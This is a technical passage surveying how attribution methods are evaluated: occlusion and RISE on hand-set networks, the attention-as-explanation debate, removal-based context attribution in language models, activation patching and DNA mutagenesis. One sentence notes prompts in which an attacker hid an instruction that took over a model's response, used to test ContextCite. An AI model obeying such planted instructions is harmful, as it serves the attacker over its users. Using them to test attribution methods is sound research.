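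The measure penalizes noisy maps heavily, because random errors of either sign add to the total. Suppose one cell of a 7 by 7 grid has a score of 0.4, and the other 48 have true scores of zero with random errors whose standard deviation is about 0.01. The absolute errors add up to about 0.38, so the correct cell gets only 51% of the total even though it stands out clearly. It is therefore useful to also report how often the highest-ranked region is correct.

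High accuracy on intact pictures also doesn't show how the network treats masked ones. A network trained to find a watermark might mistake a grey masking square on the bird's wing for the watermark. The masking map would then highlight the wing, which would correctly describe the network's response to masked pictures, although the wing plays no part in its decisions on intact ones.

### Networks with hand-set weights

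Zhang and colleagues remove any doubt about what the network uses by setting its weights themselves. Their main network looks at four patches of different colours on a dark grey background and names the colour with the most pixels. To recognise a colour, it first checks whether each of the red, green and blue values equals a target. For whole numbers, the function

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

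is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)$ is 1 only when $x = N$. The network adds the three results and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and softmax turns the counts into probabilities. Each pixel of the winning colour therefore supports the answer, each pixel of another patch counts against it, and the background has no effect.

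To imitate the unpredictable behaviour of real networks on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the counting layers through random connections. The background is a dark grey with red, green and blue values of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Black looks almost the same but is outside the design, so it activates the extra channels.

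This small difference decided whether occlusion passed their test, which required each map to have an F1 of at least 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of the map's scores that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully the map covers those pixels). Occlusion passed when it filled the hidden squares with the true background and failed when it filled them with black. Integrated Gradients also passed only with the true background as its baseline. Covering empty background with black changes the output, so occlusion assigns importance to pixels that the network doesn't use in the intact picture.

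They also ranked eight methods by F1 on the pixels that support the answer, and compared this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, three tests that need no known answer. Insertion and deletion used black in place of missing pixels. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

| Method | F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
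|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IBA (restricts the information in an inner layer) | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation (passes back only positive signals) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extremal perturbations | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSHAP (approximates Shapley values by a backward pass) | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

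The paper reports that the F1 ranking has a correlation of 0.02 with insertion, 0.47 with deletion and 0.65 with Sensitivity-N. The ranks in the table instead give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, which would make the match even worse. Either way, Integrated Gradients had the best insertion and deletion scores but came seventh of eight against the known answer.

Zhang and colleagues blame the unfamiliar colours, because the published correlations rise to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 in a version they describe as free of this effect. That comparison is hard to interpret because the second set of rankings uses all relevant pixels instead of only the supporting ones, and because the network still reacts to unfamiliar colours according to the appendix, which contradicts the main text. In a third network, which counts white pixels on black, the correlations reach 0.94 to 1.00. But there the insertion and deletion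 tests in effect count how many white pixels each map ranks early, so they almost have to agree with the known answer. The occlusion result is better evidence about the filling, since only the filling changed.

The ranking also depends on the task. The relevant pixels lie in compact patches, which suits LIME because it scores whole superpixels. LIME passed at an F1 of 0.5 with one common segmentation algorithm and failed with another. Grad-CAM came last partly because stretching its coarse map blurs the patches. It passed a separate test that smoothed the known answer to allow for this. The experiments did not include RISE.

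### Where occlusion misses redundant evidence

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The first decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Occlusion, which replaced each symbol with a vector of zeros, worked well on this network, giving a's positive scores and b's negative ones. The plain gradient gave every symbol a total score of zero.

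The next two networks both check whether a string contains an a followed at some point by a b, or one of three other such pairs, but they do it in different ways. In "aacb", the answer is yes because of the a's and the b, and the c is irrelevant. One network keeps counts. When occlusion hides either a, the other still forms a pair with the b, so both a's get zero and only the b is highlighted. This is the same leave-one-out blind spot as in the photograph of two dogs. Shapley values for the yes-or-no answer would give 1/6 to each a, 2/3 to the b and nothing to the c.

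The other network stores its current state and updates it with each symbol. It resets when it receives a vector of zeros, which was meant to represent a missing symbol, so hiding a symbol also erases everything before it. Hiding the c in "aacb" leaves only "b", which changes the answer to no, so the irrelevant c gets credit. Hiding the first a leaves "acb", which still contains a pair, so that a gets none. If the experimenter had deleted the c from the string instead, the answer would have stayed yes.

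The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket, which depends on the last bracket still open. Occlusion highlighted that open bracket only some of the time. The three gradient methods never gave any symbol a score above zero, because the network's internal functions had levelled off.

Hao also ran a deletion test on the two pair-finding networks, repeatedly removing the highest-scoring symbol and recomputing the map until no pair was left. Removing symbols from these strings always leaves a valid string, so the test avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the average share of the string removed; lower is better.

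| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Occlusion was the only method that worked on both networks, which supports the claim that masking transfers between architectures better than gradients do. But it scored best on the network where its maps assign importance to irrelevant symbols, so a map can get a good deletion score and still contain clear errors.

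### Benchmarks that include RISE

RISE did badly in a comparison of 13 methods by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*. They trained a network on pictures of simple shapes over a texture, with labels computed from the shapes, and measured how much work it takes to reshape each method's saliency map into the known correct one (0 is perfect). RISE came last on the first two datasets, where all pictures had the same background, with scores of 0.913 and 0.823. On the third, which took its backgrounds from a set of 5,640, it came ninth with 0.302. Guided backpropagation came first or tied for first on all three, with scores between 0.019 and 0.035.

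Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that results improved with varied backgrounds because the network had learned to ignore backgrounds, so masking them did less harm. A network that has seen only one background may react strongly when a mask changes that background.

The ranking is weaker evidence against RISE than it looks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues inferred from nearly perfect accuracy that their networks used the shapes, but they didn't scramble labels or check individual cues. They also used each method's default settings and treated the maps as distributions of importance, which lowers the score of a raw RISE map because of its constant offset. Subtracting the average output first might have changed RISE's rank considerably.

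Another kind of benchmark cleanly removes whole parts of an object to obtain the answer. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented species, each defined by its beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can draw the same bird without its beak and show the background behind it. Because the training set also includes birds with missing parts, the edited pictures resemble some of those used to train the network.

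Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, turned these birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They also converted each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point on the outline in turn. They defined the known importance of a part as the drop in the network's output when they redrew the bird without it. The table gives each map's overlap with this known importance, where 1 is perfect, and how well the map separates important locations from random ones, where 0.5 is chance.

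| Method | Silhouettes: overlap | Silhouettes: separation | Time series: overlap | Time series: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – |

RISE was the best method on time series but barely better than chance at separating locations in the silhouettes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that masking is particularly suited to sequences. The settings may also explain the difference, because RISE used 1,000 masks with half the cells visible on the time series, but only 600 masks with a tenth of the cells visible on the silhouettes. A species depends on a combination of parts, and masks that hide 90% of the bird will rarely show enough of them together. KernelSHAP's failure on time series may have a similar cause, since it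 treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. On the silhouettes, LIME and KernelSHAP also had the advantage of using superpixels, which Pihlgren and Främling found to affect scores more than the formula does.

The known answer in this benchmark is a leave-one-out score with an unusually good replacement value. It assigns no importance to parts that can substitute for each other, so a Shapley map that does will score lower. In the same study's test on tabular data, the known answer was the change in output when one feature was lowered by a hundredth of its range. This is nearly the definition of a gradient and, as expected, the plain gradient came first, with an overlap of 0.98. A benchmark's known answer therefore depends on how importance is defined, and the benchmark can judge a reference fairly only if both use the same definition.

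### Do results from toy models carry over?

One objection is that we can learn little about a network trained on millions of photographs by studying one that counts coloured pixels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. One of their designs has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, but size alone doesn't make its computation typical of trained networks.

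They reply that a single counterexample disproves the claim that a method works for any model. This applies especially to masking, which is trusted as a reference because it treats every network alike. If a reference gives the wrong answer on a model whose reasons are known, nobody should trust it to overrule Grad-CAM on other models.

Passing the test on one network does not prove that a method works on others, and a failure is evidence only against the settings that produced it. In AttributionLab, occlusion with black failed, but occlusion with the true background passed. Tests on a hand-built network can show that an error is possible, but not how common it is. Perhaps few trained networks restart their memory when they read a vector of zeros. But trained networks can also misread the values that replace hidden input, as happened when brain scans were classified as "healthy" after black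 patches were placed over them.

Testers can also keep a trained network and cut some of its connections. Rao and colleagues did this with two networks trained on ImageNet, using their grids of four photographs. They passed each photograph through the network separately and computed the class score from only one, so the other three could not affect it. The photograph in the opposite corner was of the same class as the scored one.

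Occlusion did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the model's output. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, because it averages gradients over the whole grid and so doesn't separate the connected copy from the disconnected one. RISE did poorly here too, perhaps again partly because of the uncorrected constant in its maps. These failures occurred with real photographs and trained weights, which answers much of the objection. But the test only detects credit given to regions that cannot affect the output, so a map that highlights the wrong part of the connected photograph still gets a perfect score.

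### A test for your own reference

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their explanation method on a model that must use a known feature before they apply it to the real model. This also reduces the toy-model problem, because the test can use the same architecture and the same kind of pictures as the real model. The version below extends their procedure so that removing the planted feature produces a familiar picture.

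1. Take pictures like those in the real study and give them two labels at random, so that nothing in the original content predicts the label.
2. Add a red square to two thirds of the pictures with the first label and a blue square to two thirds of those with the second. Make the squares about the size of one mask cell and vary their position, so that a map can't succeed by highlighting the centre. Leave the remaining pictures unchanged. The network then learns that a picture without a square could have either label.
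3. Train the network and measure its accuracy on new pictures that contain a square. Ignoring the squares would give 50%, so require at least 95%.
4. Check the dependence directly. Restoring the original pixels under a square should lower the probability of its label from nearly 1 to about 0.5, and changing its colour should reverse the answer. Moving the square to another photograph should leave the answer as it was. If any of these checks fails, the right answer is not yet known.
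5. Compute the reference maps with exactly the output, filling, grid and number of masks planned for the real study. Report how often the highest-ranked region overlaps the square, and compare this with the share of the picture that the square covers. Subtract the average output from RISE scores first.
6. Repeat the test with a fainter square and with a different cue, such as a patch of blur. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, success depended strongly on the type of cue, and the hardest cues to see are often the ones an audit most needs to find.
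7. Train another network on pictures that sometimes contain two squares of the same colour. Confirm that either square is enough, then compute the map. A leave-one-out reference should now give both squares a score near zero, which shows what it would miss in the real study.
8. If the reference fails, compute it again with the original photograph, before the square was added, as the filling. Masks elsewhere then change nothing, and a mask over the square removes exactly the planted evidence. If the map now succeeds, the filling was at fault. If it still fails, look at the number of masks, the share of cells they hide and the summary.

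## Removal as the standard for language models and DNA models

Text and DNA come in discrete units, so an experimenter can delete a word or change a letter without the grids and grey squares used to mask images. The edited input can still be unlike the training data, but researchers in both fields routinely use removal to judge explanations that take less computation. This comparison can test whether such an explanation predicts how the model's output changes when a word is deleted. Even close agreement doesn't show that the effect of deleting the word is the true explanation of the model's answer.

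### Attention weights and leave-one-out scores

In the late 2010s, many language classifiers combined an LSTM with an attention layer. The LSTM turned each word into a vector, the attention layer gave each vector a weight, and the classifier worked from the weighted average. The weights add up to one, so they look like shares of importance, and researchers often displayed them as a heatmap over the text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on classification, question answering and inference tasks. For each text they did the following:

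1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the output probabilities shift.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each word, keeping the attention weights fixed.
3. Rank the words by attention weight and compare this ranking with the other two, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

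The average correlation (τ) between attention and the leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes, and the correlation between attention and the gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. A τ of 0.3 means that two rankings agree on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, so the LSTM probably caused the lower values. Its vector for one word also contains information about the surrounding words, so a large weight on the vector for "waste" is not necessarily a large weight on the word "waste". Deleting the word removes its influence from every vector.

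Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower the correlations. They reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between leave-one-out scores and gradients, but that correlation was more than 0.2 higher on average. This rules out pure noise, but leave-one-out scores and gradients both measure changes in the output, so they could rank effects similarly even when those effects are too small to matter. Jain and Wallace also warn against treating either measure as "ground truth".

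In a second experiment, they changed only the attention weights of a trained network. One negative film review scored 0.01 when most of the attention was on "waste", and still scored 0.01 when they moved that attention to "was". Shuffling the weights at random also often made little difference. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights could not show which words were responsible for the score.

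Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second experiment. The network had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, and it might never produce the substituted weights. The search also treated each review separately. A review has 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same answer.

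They therefore trained a complete second network to reproduce the first one's predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than in the original experiment. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that could not see a word's neighbours, and measured its F1 score.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
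| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the second network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

Another model can use the original weights, which shows that they mark informative words, but the LSTM may not have relied on those words.

They also found that giving every word equal attention hardly hurt the LSTM on some datasets, which affects how to read the correlation results. On posts about hockey and baseball, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. The leave-one-out correlations for this dataset's two classes, 0.05 and 0.14, were among the lowest. Since the LSTM hardly needs its attention weights here, the dataset is a poor test of whether those weights explain anything.

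The argument over whether attention explains a model's predictions continued for years. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reply that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and they identify a part of the attention matrix that they consider necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

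### Agreement with an unproven method

After 2019, several papers cited higher agreement with established methods as evidence that their version of attention was more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether these methods agree with each other. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a baseline) and two approximations of SHAP on five datasets, and excluded closely related pairs of methods from the averages.

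| Average Kendall's τ | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Between attention and the five methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, a small transformer, attention agreed with the five methods better than they agreed with one another. If agreement measured quality, attention would be better than the methods used to judge it. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, because LIME used 1,000 samples for texts of up to 240 tokens, but noise doesn't make a method a better standard for judging attention.

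Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) add in a longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, that similar heatmaps can have unrelated rankings. For one sentence, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between the methods' rankings was 0.01. They also doubt that one ideal ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank higher.

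This objection shows that agreement with a method such as DeepLIFT does not prove an explanation faithful. It is weaker against leave-one-out scores, which Neely and colleagues did not include among their five methods. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting a word, so the low correlations do show that attention in those LSTMs predicted that effect poorly. They establish the title's claim, "Attention is not Explanation", only if we also assume that an explanation must predict the effect of deleting single words.

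The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests of each method. The 2022 version also suggests asking people whether explanations match their intuition, which is a weaker remedy because it would measure plausibility. Aswani and Shetty cite the objection but still treat reduced disagreement between methods as a gain in reliability.

### Removing passages from a prompt

Large language models often answer questions from documents placed in the prompt, and users may want to know which passages led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find out by deleting sentences:

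1. Keep the model's original answer fixed.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and record the probability that the model now gives to the same answer.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which sentences remain, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the scores.

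In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

These scores measure which passages caused the answer, not which support it. If a model misreads a passage and gives a wrong answer, deleting that passage should change the answer, so the passage gets a high score even though a citation checker would find no passage that supports the answer.

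Two measures are now common for judging such scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring passages. Exact leave-one-out scores give the largest possible drop at $k=1$ by definition. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests how well the scores predict the effect of deleting many passages at once. It sums the scores of the passages that remain after each of many random deletions, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer.

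A high LDS can fail to distinguish substitutes from joint requirements. Suppose either of two sentences, A or B, is enough for the answer and a third is irrelevant, with the same probabilities as in the photograph of two dogs. Over all eight possible deletions, the best linear scores have an LDS of 0.82. If the model instead needs both A and B, the best scores and their LDS are the same. A user who saw only these numbers could not tell whether deleting A alone would change the answer.

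Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used attention, averaged over all of the model's attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights). It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A follow-up, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gives each head its own coefficient instead. The score of a passage is then

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

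where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to passage $i$ while the model writes the answer. They chose the coefficients $\theta$ to predict the effects of random deletions, using 2,000 training examples and 32 deletions for each. That took about 64,000 runs, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. The method, AT2, performed about as well as a linear fit made separately for each answer with many deletions.

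This partly settles the earlier dispute. Attention weights contain a good deal of information about removal effects, but a plain average can hide it. The paper claims only that attention can explain a model faithfully "at least with respect to representing the effects of ablating sources". That is as much as the results can support, because both the training data and the test came from deletions.

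In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) also state explicitly that leave-one-out is their target, with the log-probability of the answer as the output. They store intermediate results for the unchanged start of the prompt, which saves about half the computation without losing accuracy. They also use two approximations, testing whole paragraphs before sentences and running a smaller model of the same family. Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. To test the fast method, they compute exact leave-one-out scores on a large model, pick out the passages with unusually high scores, and check how near the top the fast method ranks them.

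Testing paragraphs first works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On one question-answering dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.97. They differ when two sentences in a paragraph repeat a fact, because deleting either sentence does nothing but deleting the paragraph changes the answer. If the two sentences are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs look unimportant and the method discards them. Exact leave-one-out would miss them too, so scoring the method against it would not reveal the mistake.

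*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods on three models. TracLLM speeds up the search through long contexts, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples. The table gives results for one question-answering dataset; higher scores are better.

| Method | LLaMA 3 8B: top-1 drop | LLaMA 3 8B: LDS | Qwen 3 8B: top-1 drop | Qwen 3 8B: LDS |
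|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 61.7 | 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 99.8 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 50.2 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 49.8 | 0.56 |

Across the three models and three main datasets, the LDS was 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite, 0.75 to 0.94 for AttriBoT, 0.64 to 0.82 for TracLLM and 0.11 to 0.56 for TokenShapley. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure favours methods built on the same kind of removal as the measure itself. ContextCite fits the effects of random deletions, which LDS tests, and AttriBoT approximates single deletions, which the top-1 drop tests.

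That is a bias when judging which method explains best, but not when judging which method predicts a stated removal effect. AttriBoT approximates exact leave-one-out, which no method can beat on the top-1 drop, yet in the table it scored only 38.9 on LLaMA 3, while ContextCite scored 64.2. If both figures use the same deletions, AttriBoT's shortcuts must often have missed the most influential passage on that model.

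Cohen-Wang and colleagues also gave ContextCite something closer to a known-answer test. They used contexts in which an attacker had hidden an instruction that took over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage that supports an answer can have no effect, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage about an old command in a programming library. If the model learned the command in training, deleting the passage changes nothing, so it scores near zero.

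When a photograph shows two dogs, a mask can cover either one, and Shapley values divide the credit between them. A language model's memory can likewise duplicate the information in a passage, but it can't be masked. If memory alone is enough, the output is the same for every selection of passages, so leave-one-out, Shapley values and a linear fit all give the passage a score of zero.

To study this in a controlled way, they built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with six passages. Three passages came from a collection they then used to train the model further, and three came from a collection it had not seen. The passage rankings before and after this training agreed only partly, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is identical. They also tried using the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned, and the best method was right 52% of the time,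 compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues go too far in concluding that the methods are unfaithful when the context repeats what the model knows. Further training produces a different model, which may depend less on its prompt, and accurate removal scores should change when that dependence changes. Their consistency test would therefore penalise exact leave-one-out scores for correctly reflecting the change. The experiment does show that a low score has two possible meanings, and that a system that discards low-scoring passages may lose the evidence a reader needs to verify the answer.

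They also scored passages by whether the model still answers correctly after removal, instead of by the log-probability of its answer. TracLLM came first in seven of nine comparisons on this measure, although it had trailed ContextCite and usually AttriBoT on LDS. So even when removal is the standard, the choice of which output to measure can change which method ranks first.

### Patching activations inside a network

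Researchers who want to know which internal parts of a network produce an answer use the same logic, but they replace an activation instead of part of the input. Zhang and colleagues accordingly class these methods with occlusion and RISE. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The output to watch is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Activation patching then works as follows:

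1. Run the model on the France prompt and store its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Italy prompt and record the output.
3. Run the Italy prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head at one word, with the stored value from the France prompt.
4. The change in the output is that component's effect.

The replacement comes from a real run, so it is more natural than zeros. It also limits the test to what differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that the sentence is about capitals does the same thing for both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even if the model could not answer without it.

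Each component needs its own run. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens has 102,400 combinations of head and token. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of them from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. If $a$ is a component's activation for the Italy prompt, $a'$ its activation for the France prompt and $m$ the output, the estimate is

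$$\hat E=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, and it fails in the same way where the output has levelled off. Researchers can measure the error directly by patching the component.

In 2024, Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda found two ways that gradient estimates of a patch's effect can make important components look unimportant. One occurs in the softmax that turns a head's matching scores into attention weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's score is 10 higher than the second's, so its weight is 0.99995. If a patch makes the first score 10 lower than the second, the weight falls almost to zero. But the gradient before the patch is only 0.000045, and multiplying it by the change of −20 gives an estimated fall of only 0.0009.

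Their corrected method, AtP*, avoids this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards.

The other failure comes from effects that cancel. A component can influence the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1 and the effect through a later layer is −0.6, but the gradient estimates the second effect as −1. The true total is +0.4, but the estimated total is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass several times, blocking a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the later layer in this example leaves the direct effect of +1. The average no longer estimates the signed effect of a patch, so it is best used to choose which components to actually patch. The paper also shows how to bound the probability that an important component remains undetected, by patching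 random groups of components.

These improvements make the approximation more accurate but don't settle how to interpret a patch's effect. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. When they disabled the attention heads normally responsible, backup heads took over. A leave-one-out test of the original heads therefore understates their role in the intact model.

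The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris". Copying one of them from the France run into the Italy run changes the answer to "Paris", but copying one from the Italy run into the France run has no effect. If the model needs both heads, copying one into the Italy run has no effect, but copying one into the France run stops the model from answering "Paris". Patching into the Italy run corresponds to the "revealed alone" score and patching into the France run to the leave-one-out score, and a perfect gradient estimate of one would still be a poor estimate of the other.

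### Changing letters in DNA models

In genomics, neural networks take a stretch of DNA as input and predict, for instance, how strongly a protein binds to it or how active a nearby gene is. The standard way to explain a prediction is in silico mutagenesis, which changes each letter in turn to each of the other three and records the change in the output. A sequence of 1,000 letters requires 3,000 runs of the network, plus one for the original.

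Every edited sequence is a valid piece of DNA that a laboratory could make, so this test has no equivalent of the grey square. The choice of replacement still matters. Suppose the three possible changes at one position alter the output by −0.6, −0.5 and +0.8, the last because it creates a binding site for another protein. The average is −0.1, so a map of averages would make the position look unimportant. Reporting all three values avoids this problem.

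The gradient provides a shortcut here as well. The network receives each position as four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Changing letter $r$ to letter $b$ at position $i$ lowers one of these numbers by 1 and raises another by 1, so the predicted change is

$$\hat\Delta_{i,b}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,b}}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,r}}$$

One backward pass gives all 3,000 estimates. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi used this formula in 2024 to approximate in silico mutagenesis, and they judged the approximation against the full set of mutations.

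The subtraction is essential. If all four derivatives at a position are 2, gradient times input gives the letter a score of 2, but the formula correctly predicts that changing the letter has no effect to first order. The four numbers that encode a position in real DNA always add up to one, so they can't all rise or fall together, which is the only change that a derivative shared by all four describes. A study that compares plain gradient times input with mutagenesis may therefore find disagreement that this subtraction would remove.

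Biologists can also make the same mutations in cells and measure the effects. If the results differ from the network's predictions, its predictions are wrong, but the mutagenesis map may still describe the network accurately. Agreement is evidence that the network has learned something real, but it doesn't show that the map includes everything the network uses.

Suppose the network predicts high activity whenever at least one of two identical binding sites is intact. As with the two dogs, every single-change score is zero. If the output has levelled off, the gradient estimates are zero too. The shortcut then matches the standard perfectly, but neither finds the sites. Disrupting both sites at once would reveal them, but someone would have to suspect they are there or test mutations in pairs. A sequence of 1,000 letters, with three possible changes to each, has about 4.5 million pairs.

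## Working out what a disagreement means

Suppose a network labels a photograph "husky", and RISE scores the dog's head highest while Grad-CAM highlights the snow beside it. One method may have failed, but the maps can also differ because one is noisy or because they measure different things. Most of these causes are quick to test for, so it makes sense to rule them out before declaring either map wrong.

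Both maps must come from the same trained copy of the network, because one copy may rely on the head and another on the snow. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no full ranking of them can be both faithful and stable across equally good models. This result concerns different models, so it doesn't explain why two methods disagree about the same model.

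### The order of checks

1. **Sampling noise.** Compare the head's RISE score with the snow's across the batches from the stability check. If noise is the cause, the average difference will be within about two standard errors of zero. A difference of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02 is not noise. Integrated Gradients has a numerical error instead, because it averages the gradient over a limited number of steps. If its scores don't add up to the full change in output, use more steps.

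2. **Unequal resolution.** Average the RISE map over Grad-CAM's cells, or add up the Integrated Gradients scores within RISE's cells, and compare again. If resolution is the cause, the correlation should rise close to the ceiling set by noise. When Grad-CAM has 7 by 7 cells on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so two peaks 20 pixels apart are no contradiction.

3. **Replacement value.** Recompute the RISE map with a second filling, and use the same filling as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. White hardly changes snow, so a white filling gives the snow a low score even if the network relies on it. If the snow's score rises when the filling is grey, the filling probably explains the conflict. Grad-CAM uses no filling, so its map stays the same.

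4. **Watched output.** RISE usually explains a probability and Grad-CAM a class score. Suppose the snow adds 2 to the scores of both "husky" and "malamute", and the network considers no other class likely. The husky score then depends on the snow, but the husky probability doesn't. Recompute the RISE map from the class scores, which takes no new runs if you saved them for every mask. If the snow now ranks first, both maps were right about different outputs.

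5. **Quantity measured.** Hide the snow in the intact photograph, then reveal it alone in a fully hidden one, and do the same for the head. If a region's two effects differ, it interacts with other regions. *GRANITE* proves that, for explanations based on removal, interactions are the only possible source of disagreement once the output and the filling match. Then fade each region into its filling in ten steps. If the output falls in a straight line, the slope at the start predicts the effect of removal. If it stays flat and then drops, the gradient will be small even though removal has a large effect.

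6. **Failure of a method.** If a conflict remains, test both methods on a network with a planted feature. Another test replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation fails this test, that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients pass, and that results for Grad-CAM vary. A method can pass and still be uninformative. Use centred scores when testing RISE.

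The order of the checks matters because an earlier cause can be mistaken for a later one. A noisy RISE map changes with each new set of masks, so changing what fills the masked regions will seem to matter even if it doesn't. Several causes can also be present at once, so it helps to keep each correction in place when moving to the next check and to record how much of the disagreement it removed.

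### When the gradient is near zero but removal matters

On a linear model, masking and gradient methods give the same scores if they use the same replacement. For an input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ and replacement $b_i$, the leave-one-out score, the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and RISE's visible-minus-hidden difference all equal $w_i(x_i-b_i)$. Gradient times input does too if $b_i$ is zero. If the scores differ by more than sampling noise under these conditions, the code contains an error.

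Gradients and perturbation tests can disagree without either being wrong once the output levels off. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. At $x=1$ the output is 0.993 and the gradient is only 0.034, so lowering $x$ to 0.99 changes the output by only 0.0003, but setting $x$ to zero takes the output to zero.

Integrated Gradients gives the full 0.993. With only five equally spaced steps, ending at the real input, it gives 0.58, an error that can be detected because the total falls short of 0.993. Masking can also miss the effect if the fill leaves too much of the input in place. For example, a blur that leaves half of the input's strength lowers the output by only 0.075.

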